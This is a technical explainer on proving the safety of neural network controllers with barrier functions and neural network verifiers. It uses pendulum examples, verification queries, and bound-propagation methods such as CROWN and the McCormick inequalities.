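# Certifying the safety of neural network controllers with barrier functions and neural network verifiers

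## Safe sets, barrier functions and learned controllers

A barrier function is a tool from control theory for proving that a machine under automatic control will never enter a dangerous state. It assigns a number to every state of the machine, and the number is negative for every dangerous state. If certain inequalities hold, a machine that starts in a state with a non-negative number will always remain in such states. Engineers have applied barrier functions to cruise control, walking robots and aircraft, and more recently to learned controllers. These controllers are neural networks, which are functions built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps, with weights set by training. Nobody can tell whether such a controller is safe just by inspecting its weights. The barrier function is often a neural network too, in which case checking the inequalities requires a special program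 called a neural network verifier.

### A pendulum with a weak motor

Picture a pendulum balanced upright on a motor. Its state x consists of the angle θ from the vertical, in radians, and the angular velocity ω. These two numbers are all that anyone needs to predict its motion once the motor's torque is known. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes. Cao, Fu and Bayen (2024), in *Pareto Control Barrier Function for Inner Safe Set Maximization Under Input Constraints*, use the simple form

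dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = sin θ + u,

where the control input u is the torque, which must lie between −1 and 1. The term sin θ is gravity, which pushes a leaning pendulum further over. This is a continuous-time model, because it gives a rate of change at every instant. A discrete-time model gives the next state from the present one, x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), and suits controllers that act at fixed ticks of a clock.

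A controller maps the state to an input, and π denotes a learned controller. Connecting it to the pendulum produces the closed loop dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). The starting state alone then determines the trajectory, which is the state's path over time.

The safe set S contains the states the user allows. Cao and colleagues allow angles up to π/3, or 60 degrees, on either side. At first sight the motor looks strong enough for this, since gravity at 60 degrees pulls with only 0.87 against a maximum torque of 1. The motor can hold the pendulum still anywhere in S. Stopping a moving pendulum is harder. Under full braking, u = −1, the quantity ω²/2 shrinks by 1 − sin θ per radian travelled, so an outward swing stops in time only if

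ω²/2 ≤ π/3 − θ + 1/2 − cos θ.

This allows a speed of about 1.05 at the upright position, 0.56 at 30 degrees and zero at 60 degrees. A pendulum that swings outward faster than this is still in S, but it will leave S whatever the controller does. *Safety Control Synthesis with Input Limits* (2018) calls this limit the "point of no return". In its simulation, a tracking task would have carried a pendulum just past that point, but a safety controller braked at full strength beforehand and brought it to rest.

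So we usually cannot prove that every state in S is harmless. The realistic aim is to certify a smaller set C inside S that is forward invariant, meaning that every trajectory that starts in C stays in C. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes such a set for a pendulum whose angle and angular velocity must both stay within π/6 of zero.

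### Why simulation cannot settle the matter

Simulating the closed loop from many starting states can find faults, but it cannot show that there are none, because each run covers only one of infinitely many starting states. Prajna (2005), in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification*, warned that simulation alone may miss bad behaviour. The number of runs also grows rapidly with the number of state variables, as Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*. A grid with 100 values per variable requires 10,000 runs for the pendulum and 10²⁴ for a quadrotor with twelve state variables, and the states between grid points remain untested.

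Some methods cover every starting state at once, but only for a limited time. *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) treats a pendulum, controlled by a neural network, that starts with angle and velocity within 0.35 of zero and must keep both within 0.5. The paper checks whether any starting state leads to an unsafe one within K steps. If none does, the pendulum could still become unsafe at step K + 1. Reachability analysis, which encloses all the states a system can reach, has a similar difficulty with unlimited time, and the enclosures require heavy computation for nonlinear systems. Barrier functions avoid both problems because they only require a check on the direction of motion at each state, without computing trajectories.

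### The three requirements

Let h be a differentiable function that gives a number for each state, and let C be the set where h(x) ≥ 0. For a fixed closed loop, h proves safety if it meets three requirements:

1. Every initial state lies in C, so h(x) ≥ 0 there.
2. No unsafe state lies in C, so h(x) < 0 at every state outside S.
3. The derivative condition holds at every state of C: ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) + αh(x) ≥ 0, for some constant α > 0.

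The gradient ∇h(x) lists how fast h changes with each state variable. Its dot product with dx/dt is therefore the rate at which h changes as the system moves. The derivative condition lets h fall, but only more and more slowly as h nears zero.

To see why h can then never become negative, write h(t) for its value along a trajectory and multiply the condition by the positive number e^(αt):

d/dt [e^(αt) h(t)] = e^(αt) [dh/dt + αh(t)] ≥ 0.

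The quantity h(t)e^(αt) never decreases, so h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt). At worst, h decays exponentially toward zero without crossing it. A larger α lets the system approach the edge of the safe set faster.

This argument has a small gap if the derivative condition holds only inside C, because the inequality no longer applies once the trajectory leaves C. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) closes the gap by requiring that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary of C. The argument can fail without this requirement. For example, if a single state variable x has dx/dt = 1 and h(x) = −x², then C is the single point 0, where h and its gradient are both zero. The derivative condition holds there, but the system leaves C immediately.

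The pendulum is simple enough to do by hand. Choose

h(θ, ω) = 1/4 − θ² − θω − ω²

and the controller u = −sin θ − θ − ω, which cancels gravity and adds a spring and some friction. Suppose the pendulum starts with θ and ω both within 0.25 of zero. At those states θ² + θω + ω² is at most 0.1875, so they all lie in C. The set C is a tilted ellipse, on which the angle never exceeds 0.58 (33 degrees), well inside S. Throughout C the controller's torque stays between −1 and 1. Finally, working out the derivative gives dh/dt = θ² + θω + ω², which is never negative, so the derivative condition holds for any α. This pendulum will stay within 33 degrees for ever, and nobody had to solve its equations of motion.

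The ellipse is conservative because it covers only about a fifth, by area, of the states from which the motor could keep the pendulum within 60 degrees. A better h would certify more of them. If a neural network replaces the hand-made controller, dh/dt no longer simplifies to an expression whose sign is obvious.

### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

Two different notions go by similar names, and mixing them up leads to wrong conclusions about what someone has proved.

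A barrier certificate applies to a system with no control input left to choose. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the method for verifying safety, including the safety of systems that switch between modes. Its function B is positive on unsafe states and non-positive on initial states, so its sign is opposite to that of h. The basic theorem requires that B not increase where it equals zero, whatever the disturbance within a stated range. Ames, Coogan and colleagues trace the underlying idea to a theorem Nagumo proved in the 1940s about when a set is invariant.

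A control barrier function concerns a system whose controller is still open. It asks only that, at every state of C, at least one admissible input satisfy the derivative condition:

max over admissible u of ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

An earlier version for control systems, from the 2000s, required an input that makes dh/dt ≥ 0. The form now in use dates from 2014, and Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. They argued that forbidding h to decrease anywhere in C is far too strict, because the system could then never leave any smaller set on which h exceeds some level once inside it. The term αh removes this restriction. They also proved that, under mild assumptions, some version of the relaxed condition holds for every closed and bounded forward invariant set, though αh may have to be replaced by another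 increasing function of h.

In practice, engineers use a control barrier function in a safety filter, which is software that sits between a controller and the motors. The controller, which may be a neural network or a human operator, proposes an input, and the filter replaces it with the nearest admissible input that satisfies the derivative condition. For many machines the dynamics are linear in the input u, so the condition is a linear constraint on u, and finding the nearest input is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers solve in milliseconds. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the current standard form, with the same linear term αh.

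The ellipse from the pendulum example also works as a control barrier function. With α = 1, the filter accepts any torque up to 0.53 at θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.1, near the middle of C, so it leaves a proposed torque of zero unchanged. The stricter rule dh/dt ≥ 0 would require a torque of −0.20 or less even here. At θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2, where the pendulum is close to the edge of C and moving outward, the filter accepts only torques of −0.44 or less, so it replaces a proposed torque of zero with a push back toward the vertical.

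Input limits make such filters harder to build. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the quadratic program may have no solution when safety and actuator constraints conflict. The maximum in the definition must therefore be taken over only the torques the motor can deliver. If a function passes the test only with unlimited torque, the filter may have no safe torque available when it needs to intervene.

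Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a filter of this family on a modified F-16 fighter, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The filter enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position while a human pilot flew, and the limits held even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. It blends the pilot's command with a prepared backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program. It gives the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft nears the edge of the region from which the manoeuvre still works.

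A barrier certificate proves safety for the closed loop with one particular neural network controller, so retraining the network voids the proof. A control barrier function shows that a safe input is always available, but the safety guarantee holds only while a filter enforces the derivative condition. With the filter in place, the network can change without voiding the guarantee.

### Neural barrier functions and verifiers

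Finding a suitable h is the hard part, and for a long time it took a specialist's intuition about the system. Prajna and Jadbabaie automated the search with sum-of-squares programming, which looks for a polynomial h and proves inequalities by writing polynomials as sums of squares. According to Dawson, Gao and Fan's *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), people looked for alternatives because this technique needs polynomial dynamics and scales poorly to systems with many state variables. A neural network has neither restriction built in. Training adjusts its weights until the three requirements hold at a large sample of states, and a bigger network can represent a more complicated shape and so certify more of S. An early example is *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), which trained a controller and a barrier function together and then verified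 both, on systems including an inverted pendulum. But training on samples, like simulation, can miss states where the requirements fail. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues identify verification after training as the main bottleneck, which limits the size of the networks.

A neural network verifier performs that check. The user supplies a function F and a box, meaning a lower and an upper limit for each state variable, and the verifier tries to prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in the box. For a barrier function, F combines h, its gradient, the dynamics and any learned controller. The verifier computes a lower bound on F that holds throughout the box. If the bound is positive, the claim is proved. If not, the verifier splits the box into smaller pieces and tries again, because the bounds tighten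 as the pieces shrink. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier, which returns one of three answers: "verified" if it proves the claim, "falsified" if it finds a state where the claim fails, and "unknown" if it runs out of time first.

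## How the safety conditions become a verification query

A neural network verifier takes a function and a box as input, so the requirements for a barrier function must be translated into that form. The derivative condition applies on the certified set C, which h defines and which is usually curved. Another requirement concerns every state outside S. A small error in the translation can make the verifier reject a good barrier function or accept a bad one.

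### Why not check the whole box?

One way to check the derivative condition on C is to draw a box D around C and test the condition at every state in D. Passing this test proves that the condition holds on C, but Li and colleagues warn that even a valid barrier function is likely to fail it.

The condition dh/dt ≥ −αh demands more outside C, where h is negative. Inside C the right-hand side is negative or zero, so h may fall. Outside C it is positive, so h must rise, and faster the further it is below zero. In effect, the system would have to be moving back toward C from everywhere in the box. If C is nearly as large as the motor allows, the corners of the pendulum's box contain states where the pendulum is swinging outward too fast to stop. Any h that decreases with distance from C will keep falling there, which violates the condition. This violation doesn't affect safety, because a pendulum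 that starts in C never reaches those corners.

*Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Knoedler et al., 2023) imposes the stronger requirement, that the derivative condition hold on all of S. By a theorem the paper cites, C is then also asymptotically stable within S, so a system that a disturbance pushes slightly out of C will drift back. The paper verifies such a function for a pendulum, but the motor's maximum torque is more than twice gravity's, so few states in S are unrecoverable. The requirement is harder to satisfy with a weak motor, because more states are unrecoverable.

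### From an implication to a disjunction

Safety only requires an implication: *if* h(x) ≥ 0, *then* the derivative condition holds at x. An implication "if A then B" fails only when A is true and B is false, so it is equivalent to "not A, or B". For a fixed controller this gives a claim about every state of the box:

for all x in D:  h(x) < 0  or  ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) + αh(x) ≥ 0.

The first half is true at states outside C and false at states inside it, so the derivative condition has to hold only inside C.

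Li and colleagues prove the corresponding criterion for control barrier functions. Let D be a box that contains C, and let B(x) be the largest value of ∇h(x)·f(x, u) + αh(x) over the admissible inputs u. Then h is a control barrier function if and only if, at every x in D, either B(x) ≥ 0 or h(x) < 0. Because this condition is necessary as well as sufficient, a valid function fails the check only if the verifier's bounds are too loose or the verifier runs out of time.

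In practice there is a small catch, which turns out to be useful. The programming interface of their verifier accepts only strict inequalities, so the user has to ask for B(x) > 0. A function for which B touches zero somewhere in C cannot pass. In exchange, the strict version closes the gap in the invariance proof that Ames and colleagues closed by requiring a non-zero gradient on the boundary of C. On the boundary h = 0, so the strict inequality becomes ∇h·(dx/dt) > 0, which is impossible if ∇h is zero. Wang and colleagues, whose test is not strict, argue instead that a network with tanh activations will almost surely never have a zero gradient there. (The tanh function is a smooth S-shaped curve.)

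### Keeping C inside S

The criterion of Li and colleagues proves that C is forward invariant, but it does not mention the user's safe set S. Vertovec and colleagues write the full claim as two conditions:

for all x in S:  h(x) < 0  or  B(x) ≥ 0;

for all x outside S:  h(x) < 0.

The second line is the containment query. Without it, a certificate can pass even though the system leaves the safe region. For example, the hand-made pendulum certificate, h = 1/4 − θ² − θω − ω², has a certified set C that reaches an angle of 33 degrees. If the user tightens the safe limit from 60 degrees to 20, the invariance query on a box around C still succeeds, because h, the controller and the dynamics haven't changed. But a pendulum at θ = 0.34 (19.5 degrees) and ω = 0.2 is in C and within the new limit, and it swings out to almost 22 degrees before it turns back. The containment query fails, because h is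 positive at some states beyond 20 degrees.

The unsafe states are often a union of a few boxes, though rarely a single box. For the pendulum, they are two slabs, one on each side of the allowed angles. Boxes also suffice in a navigation task that Wang and colleagues use, where a robot must avoid a rectangular obstacle and keep each component of its velocity within ±1. If S has a curved edge and is described by s(x) ≥ 0 for some function s, the same trick works again, and the verifier checks that s(x) ≥ 0 or h(x) < 0 everywhere in a surrounding box.

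Some methods handle containment differently. *SEEV* (2024) uses a separate optimization to search the boundary of C for a state outside S. This takes less computation than covering all the unsafe states, but it cannot find an unsafe region that lies wholly in the interior of C, such as an obstacle in the middle of a room. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) assume containment in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*, because subtracting a large enough constant from h shrinks C until it fits inside S. But proving that the constant is large enough requires the same containment query. The subtraction also moves the boundary of C, so the derivative condition must be checked again for the new function. If h peaks at an unsafe state, C may be empty by the time it fits inside S.

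If the user has named a set of initial states, a further query must confirm that h(x) ≥ 0 on all of them.

### Keeping C inside the box

A proof can fail if D does not contain C. Consider a single state variable with dx/dt = 1, where S is the interval from −2 to 2 and h(x) = 4 − x². Here C equals S, so it contains no unsafe states. With α = 1, the derivative expression is 4 − 2x − x². If D is the box from −1 to 1, the expression is at least 1 throughout D, and a verifier would return "verified". The system still drifts out of S, because the expression is negative beyond x = 1.24, in a part of C that lies outside D and was not checked.

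A simple remedy is to verify that h is negative on every face of D. A trajectory that starts in the part of C inside D could then leave D only if h first became negative, which the invariance query rules out. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, so this adds 2n small queries. In the drift example, h equals 3 at both ends of the box, so this check fails and exposes the error. The formula of Vertovec and colleagues gives the same protection automatically when there is a gap between S and the edge of the region under study, since h is then negative in a band along the entire edge.

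Sometimes C has to touch a face of the box. Li and colleagues handle this case for stability certificates, which prove that a system settles at a chosen state. They add the condition that the system's velocity must not point outward through a face wherever the set meets it. For a barrier function, this becomes another disjunction on each face: h(x) < 0 or n·f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0, where n is the face's outward normal.

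Methods that check only the boundary of C can similarly miss part of the region they need to check. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the state space into a grid and looks for cells that the boundary passes through, keeping those where h has different signs at different corners. This works if h is nearly monotonic within each cell, as the paper assumes. Otherwise, the boundary can enter and leave through the same side of a cell while h has the same sign at every corner, and the method wrongly discards that cell. A certified bound on h over the whole cell would remove the need for this assumption.

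### Choosing the input

When the controller is fixed, the user substitutes π(x) for u, and the derivative expression becomes a function of x alone. The substitution should include the motor's limits. If the network can output a torque of 1.4 but the motor delivers at most 1, the dynamics must use the clipped torque. Otherwise, the proof applies to a stronger motor than the real one. The verifier of Li and colleagues supports clipping to the range from −1 to 1 as a standard operation.

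A control barrier function needs the maximum over u. Write the dynamics as dx/dt = f₀(x) + g(x)u, which is linear in u, and let v(x) = ∇h(x)·g(x). This vector has one entry per input, and each entry measures how strongly that input raises h. Then

B(x) = ∇h(x)·f₀(x) + max over admissible u of v(x)·u + αh(x).

At any given state, v(x) is a fixed list of numbers, so the quantity to maximize is linear in u. If the admissible inputs form a polytope (a region with flat sides, such as a box), a linear function reaches its maximum at one of the corners, or vertices. B(x) is therefore the largest of finitely many expressions, one for each vertex.

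For the pendulum there are two vertices, u = −1 and u = 1. But a box of m inputs has 2^m vertices, which means more than a million for a robot with 20 motors. Fortunately there is no need to list them. In a box, the choice of one input does not restrict the others, so each can be maximized separately:

max over u of v·u = Σⱼ max(vⱼ·uⱼ,min, vⱼ·uⱼ,max).

Each input takes its upper limit where vⱼ is positive and its lower limit where vⱼ is negative. With twenty motors, the formula has twenty terms. Hu and colleagues use it instead of searching the vertices, and Vertovec and colleagues also use it. Liu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls*, writes each term using the midpoint mⱼ and half-width rⱼ of the input's range. In the sign convention used here, each term is mⱼvⱼ + rⱼ|vⱼ|. If instead the length of the vector u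 is limited to ū, the maximum is ū times the length of v.

Taking maxima is not enough when one input has to satisfy several conditions at once, because the inputs that satisfy one condition might not satisfy another. Liu, for example, wants the same input to keep the system safe and bring it closer to a target. The solution uses Farkas' lemma, which states that a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them, with non-negative weights, is a contradiction. This means that no admissible input works at x exactly when some weights produce a contradiction there, so a solver can search for x and the weights together. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) applies the same idea to polytopes of inputs, which may have far more vertices than sides. The query needs one extra variable for each inequality.

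### One input for a whole subdomain

The best vertex depends on the state, which complicates verification over whole subdomains. For the hand-made pendulum certificate, v = −(θ + 2ω), so the best torque is −1 where θ + 2ω is positive and +1 where it is negative. With α = 1, at θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2, a torque of −1 gives the derivative expression a value of 0.39, while a torque of +1 gives −1.01. At the mirror-image state, θ = −0.3 and ω = −0.2, the two values swap.

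The box |θ| ≤ 0.3, |ω| ≤ 0.2 contains both states. B(x) is at least 0.25 throughout this box, but neither torque works at every state in it. A verifier that tries one vertex at a time will fail to decide the box, although the certificate is valid there.

Zhang and colleagues' safety condition allows a different input at each state, but the inequality they compute uses a single input for a whole subdomain. They first bound the derivative over the subdomain, then pick the input that minimizes that bound (their h has the opposite sign). This is sound because if one input works throughout the subdomain, every state there has an input that works. It is conservative because every state can have such an input even when no single input works for all of them.

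Splitting usually solves the problem. If B(x) is positive at some state, the best vertex there gives a positive value, and by continuity the same vertex also works at all nearby states. For the pendulum, three rounds of halving divide the box into pieces small enough that one torque works throughout each piece. The problem would persist in arbitrarily small pieces only if the margin were zero.

The same thing happens with the two halves of the main disjunction. A subdomain that straddles the boundary of C contains states with h ≥ 0, so a verifier that checks one alternative at a time must prove the derivative condition on the entire subdomain, including the part outside C. In practice, the condition must therefore hold slightly beyond C.

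### Combining conditions

A query can contain any mixture of AND and OR. Suppose the user wants to verify the derivative condition with a controller that is not clipped and also show that its torque never exceeds the motor's limits in C. The requirement is

h(x) < 0  or  (derivative condition  and  π(x) ≤ 1  and  π(x) ≥ −1).

Any such formula has an equivalent in conjunctive normal form, which is a list of clauses joined by AND, where each clause contains only inequalities joined by OR. Here there are three clauses:

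- h(x) < 0 or the derivative condition holds;
- h(x) < 0 or π(x) ≤ 1;
- h(x) < 0 or π(x) ≥ −1.

According to Li and colleagues, their verifier handles each clause separately, and all of them must succeed. Within a clause, it computes bounds for all the alternatives in parallel. A subdomain is finished for that clause as soon as one alternative has a positive lower bound there. This alternative can differ between subdomains. Deep inside C it is the derivative condition, and far outside C it is the condition on the sign of h.

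The low-level queries that verifiers accept often do not support OR, according to *Verifying a specification* in the documentation of Vehicle, a language for writing neural network specifications. Verifiers without OR support search for a state that satisfies several inequalities at once. They can still check the barrier condition, because a counterexample to "h(x) < 0 or B(x) ≥ 0" is a state where h(x) ≥ 0 *and* B(x) < 0. The complete safety claim needs one search for each clause and region. Vehicle generates queries of this kind automatically and combines the answers.

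### One computation graph

The derivative expression combines a neural network, its gradient, the laws of motion and possibly a second network for the controller. A verifier of this kind represents them all as a single computation graph, in which each node performs one elementary operation, such as addition, multiplication or a sine, and passes its result to later nodes.

Computing the gradient ∇h requires extra nodes in the computation graph. Take a network with one hidden layer, h(x) = w·tanh(Wx + b) + c, where W, w, b and c are the trained weights. Its forward pass computes z = Wx + b, then a = tanh(z), then h = w·a + c. By the chain rule, computing ∇h means multiplying each entry of w by the slope of tanh at that neuron, 1 − a², and then multiplying the result by W. These are again elementary operations, and they reuse the value a from the forward pass. Li and colleagues' software adds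 these nodes automatically, working backward from the output as training software does when it computes gradients. It can then bound ∇h in the same way as h. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) used this construction earlier to measure how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. It also covers networks built from the ReLU function, max(0, z), which has a kink at zero and therefore no slope there. For these networks, it uses a generalized gradient that allows every slope from 0 to 1 at the kink.

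The rest of the graph computes the dynamics, forms the dot product with ∇h and adds αh. In pseudocode, the whole task for a control barrier function with box limits on the inputs looks like this:

```
function outputs(x):
    value    = h(x)
    gradient = jacobian(value, x)
    v        = gradient · g(x)
    push     = sum over j of max(v[j]*u_min[j], v[j]*u_max[j])
    change   = gradient · f0(x) + push + alpha*value
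    return [value, change]

invariance:   for all x in D:              value < 0  OR  change > 0
faces:        for all x on each face of D: value < 0
containment:  for all x in each unsafe box: value < 0
start:        for all x in the initial box: value > 0

certificate is valid if all four return "verified"
```

For a fixed controller, the lines for `v` and `push` are not needed, and `change` becomes `gradient · f(x, clip(pi(x))) + alpha*value`. The unsafe boxes only need to cover the unsafe part of D, because the proof shows that the system stays inside D.

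### Verified, falsified, unknown

The verifier of Li and colleagues usually begins by looking for a counterexample. It takes a large batch of states and moves each one, within the box, in the direction that brings the condition closest to failure. If it finds no counterexample, it computes bounds once over the whole box, and if those are inconclusive, it begins to split. Other tools give the same three answers under different names. Intelligent Control Lab's *Problem Outline*, which documents another verifier, lists them as "holds", "violated" and "unknown".

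A "verified" result applies only to the dynamics, the box and the value of α in the query.

If the verifier returns "falsified" for the invariance query, its counterexample is a state in C where h would fall too fast, so h is not a valid barrier function for this α. The system may still be safe, and a different h might prove it. If h is positive at the counterexample, a larger α may be enough, since it increases the term αh. If h is zero there, changing α has no effect, and either the barrier function or the controller must change.

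An "unknown" result leaves open whether the certificate is valid. Wang and colleagues make this point about their own method, which is sound but not complete. It stops splitting when the pieces reach a minimum size, treats the undecided ones as violations, and adds their centres to the training data as counterexamples, although the condition may hold at some of them. Vertovec and colleagues distinguish real violations from undecided cases by running a second test with the opposite bounds. If an upper bound on the derivative expression is negative at a state in C, the counterexample is real. If neither test succeeds, they split the region and try again.

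## Computing guaranteed bounds on the barrier condition

The tightness of a verifier's lower bounds largely determines whether it returns "verified" or "unknown". The exact minimum of the function F over a box would be the ideal bound, but finding it is as hard as the original problem. A certified bound must take little computation, because one proof can require millions of bounds, and it must be close enough to the true minimum to be useful.

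### Interval arithmetic and what it forgets

The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes a range for every intermediate quantity. If a lies between 1 and 3 and b lies between 0 and 1, then a − b lies between 0 and 3. Similar rules cover products, sines and activations, and the resulting bounds are always sound.

Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because it lets each term take its worst value independently of the others. For x between −1 and 1, it bounds x − x between −2 and 2 because it treats the two occurrences of x as separate variables. The bounds on barrier conditions are very loose because these conditions add large terms that partly cancel.

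The hand-made pendulum certificate shows the effect. Its gradient is (−2θ − ω, −θ − 2ω), and in the closed loop dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ − ω. Therefore

dh/dt = (−2θ − ω)·ω + (−θ − 2ω)·(−θ − ω).

In the small box where θ runs from 0.2 to 0.3 and ω from 0.1 to 0.2, the first product lies between −0.16 and −0.05, and the second between 0.12 and 0.35. Interval arithmetic adds the two lower limits, which gives dh/dt ≥ −0.04 and does not determine the sign of dh/dt. The true minimum is 0.07. The interval bound is too low because the products reach their minimums at opposite corners of the box, the first at θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.2 and the second at θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1.

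### Bound propagation

Bound propagation avoids much of this loss by bounding each quantity with linear functions of the state instead of constants, so terms that share a variable can cancel. Researchers often call the method CROWN, after a 2018 algorithm for testing the robustness of neural networks. Li and colleagues described it for general computation graphs.

The first step is to replace each nonlinear operation with a linear relaxation, a pair of linear functions that bound it from below and above. These bounds only have to hold for inputs the operation can receive when x is in the box. Weighted sums are already linear, so they need no relaxation.

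For ReLU(z) = max(0, z), let the input z range from l to u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and its output is exactly z. If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0. The neuron is uncertain if l < 0 < u, and then

s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where s can be any slope from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and the lower line passes through the kink. Smooth functions work in a similar way. Between 0 and π the sine curve bends downward, so a chord lies below it and a tangent lies above it.

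In the second step, the verifier works backward from the output to the state, replacing each operation with one of these linear functions. To keep a valid lower bound on F, it uses the lower function where an operation has a positive coefficient and the upper function where the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the state, a·x + b, that lies below F everywhere in the box.

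The third step minimizes that function, which needs no search. Each state variable contributes separately, so the minimum takes the lower limit of x_j where a_j is positive and the upper limit where a_j is negative:

```
function lower_bound(F, box):
    for each nonlinear node i:
        find the range of its inputs over the box
        choose linear functions  lower[i] <= node[i] <= upper[i]

    expression = output of F
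    for each node i, from the output back to the state:
        c = coefficient of node i in expression
        if c >= 0:  replace node i by lower[i]
        else:       replace node i by upper[i]

    # expression is now a·x + b
    return b + sum over j of (a[j]*low[j]  if a[j] >= 0
                              else a[j]*high[j])
```

Here is a complete example with two neurons:

F(θ, ω) = ReLU(θ + ω + 2) − ReLU(θ − ω) + 1.5,

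where θ and ω each lie between −1 and 1. The first neuron's input ranges from 0 to 4, so its output is exactly θ + ω + 2. The second neuron's input z = θ − ω ranges from −2 to 2, so this neuron is uncertain. It has a negative coefficient in F and therefore needs the upper line, z/2 + 1. Substituting both gives

F ≥ (θ + ω + 2) − (θ − ω)/2 − 1 + 1.5 = θ/2 + 3ω/2 + 2.5.

Both coefficients are positive, so the lower bound is smallest at θ = ω = −1, where it equals 0.5. This proves that F is positive. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 − 2 + 1.5 = −0.5, which is too loose to prove this. The true minimum of F is 1.5, also at θ = ω = −1. The first bound is 1 lower there because the second neuron's input is 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 but its upper line equals 1.

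The algorithm needs the input range of every nonlinear node before choosing the lines. According to Li and colleagues, the simplest and tightest way to find a node's input range is to run the same algorithm on the part of the graph that ends at that node. The recursion stops at the state, whose range is the box. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training, and a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

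### Products and the McCormick inequalities

A product of two varying quantities needs a relaxation of its own. Suppose p lies between p₁ and p₂, and q lies between q₁ and q₂. Neither p − p₁ nor q − q₁ can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying out (p − p₁)(q − q₁) ≥ 0 gives a linear lower bound on pq, and the other combinations of limits give three more bounds:

pq ≥ q₁p + p₁q − p₁q₁

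pq ≥ q₂p + p₂q − p₂q₂

pq ≤ q₁p + p₂q − p₂q₁

pq ≤ q₂p + p₁q − p₁q₂

These are the McCormick inequalities. A verifier can use either lower bound or any weighted average of the two, and the same goes for the upper bounds.

They settle the pendulum example. In the first product, p = −2θ − ω lies between −0.8 and −0.5, and q = ω lies between 0.1 and 0.2. The first inequality gives a lower bound of −0.2θ − 0.9ω + 0.08. In the second product, both factors are negative, and the second inequality gives 0.7θ + ω − 0.12. The sum is

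dh/dt ≥ 0.5θ + 0.1ω − 0.04,

whose minimum over the box is 0.07. In this case the bound equals the true minimum, because both inequalities happen to be exact at the corner where dh/dt is smallest.

Some error generally remains, but it is at most (p₂ − p₁)(q₂ − q₁)/4 if the verifier uses the larger of the two lower bounds at each point. Halving both ranges divides this maximum by four, which is why splitting a box helps.

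### Why barrier conditions are harder than robustness queries

In a typical robustness query, a verifier checks whether a small change to an image can change a network's classification. The computation graph for this query consists of weighted sums, which need no relaxation, and activation functions, which each take one input. A barrier condition also contains the dot product ∇h(x)·f(x, u), whose factors both depend nonlinearly on the state.

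The gradient already contains products in any network with more than one hidden layer. For two hidden layers,

∇h = w·D₂·W₂·D₁·W₁,

where W₁, W₂ and w hold the weights, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices of activation slopes. Each entry of ∇h is a sum of terms that contain one slope from each layer, multiplied together. Multiplying by the dynamics adds another factor. Every multiplication loosens the bound a little, and a deeper network has more of them.

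The slopes are also awkward to bound because, although tanh always increases, its slope, 1 − tanh²(z), rises to a maximum of 1 at z = 0 and then falls.

The barrier condition for discrete-time systems does not involve the gradient of h, because it compares h at the next state with h at the present one. Evaluating it only requires feeding the output of the dynamics into the network for h. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2023) used ordinary bound propagation here, with networks of hundreds of neurons in several hidden layers. For continuous-time systems, researchers had to find ways to bound the gradient and its product with the dynamics.

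### Adding the gradient to the graph

The most general solution is to add gradient nodes to the graph and run unmodified bound propagation on it. auto_LiRPA, the library that computes the bounds in Li and colleagues' verifier, does this by relaxing the activation slopes and bounding the products with the McCormick inequalities.

This works for any network and any dynamics built from supported operations, which include division, exponentials, trigonometric functions and common activations. Adding a new operation only requires a pair of linear bounds for it.

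However, breaking a function into small steps can loosen the bounds. The slope of tanh is 1 − a², where a is the neuron's output. If the input z runs from −1 to 2, then a runs from −0.76 to 0.96. Software that treated the two factors in a × a as unrelated would get a lower bound of −0.73 for a² and an upper bound of 1.73 for the slope, although the slope never exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues note that auto_LiRPA has a dedicated rule for the slope of tanh, which avoids this problem. But the tool still relaxes the slopes layer by layer with linear functions.

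### A shortcut for ReLU networks

In 2024, Hu and colleagues found a simpler method for ReLU networks. The slope of a ReLU is 1 where the neuron is active and 0 where it is inactive. Over a box, the verifier sets the slope to 1 if the neuron is always active, sets it to 0 if the neuron is always inactive, and bounds it between 0 and 1 if the neuron could be either. These bounds do not vary with x within the box, so the bounds on ∇h are constants. Multiplying linear bounds on the dynamics by these constants keeps them linear on any box where the dynamics do not change sign.

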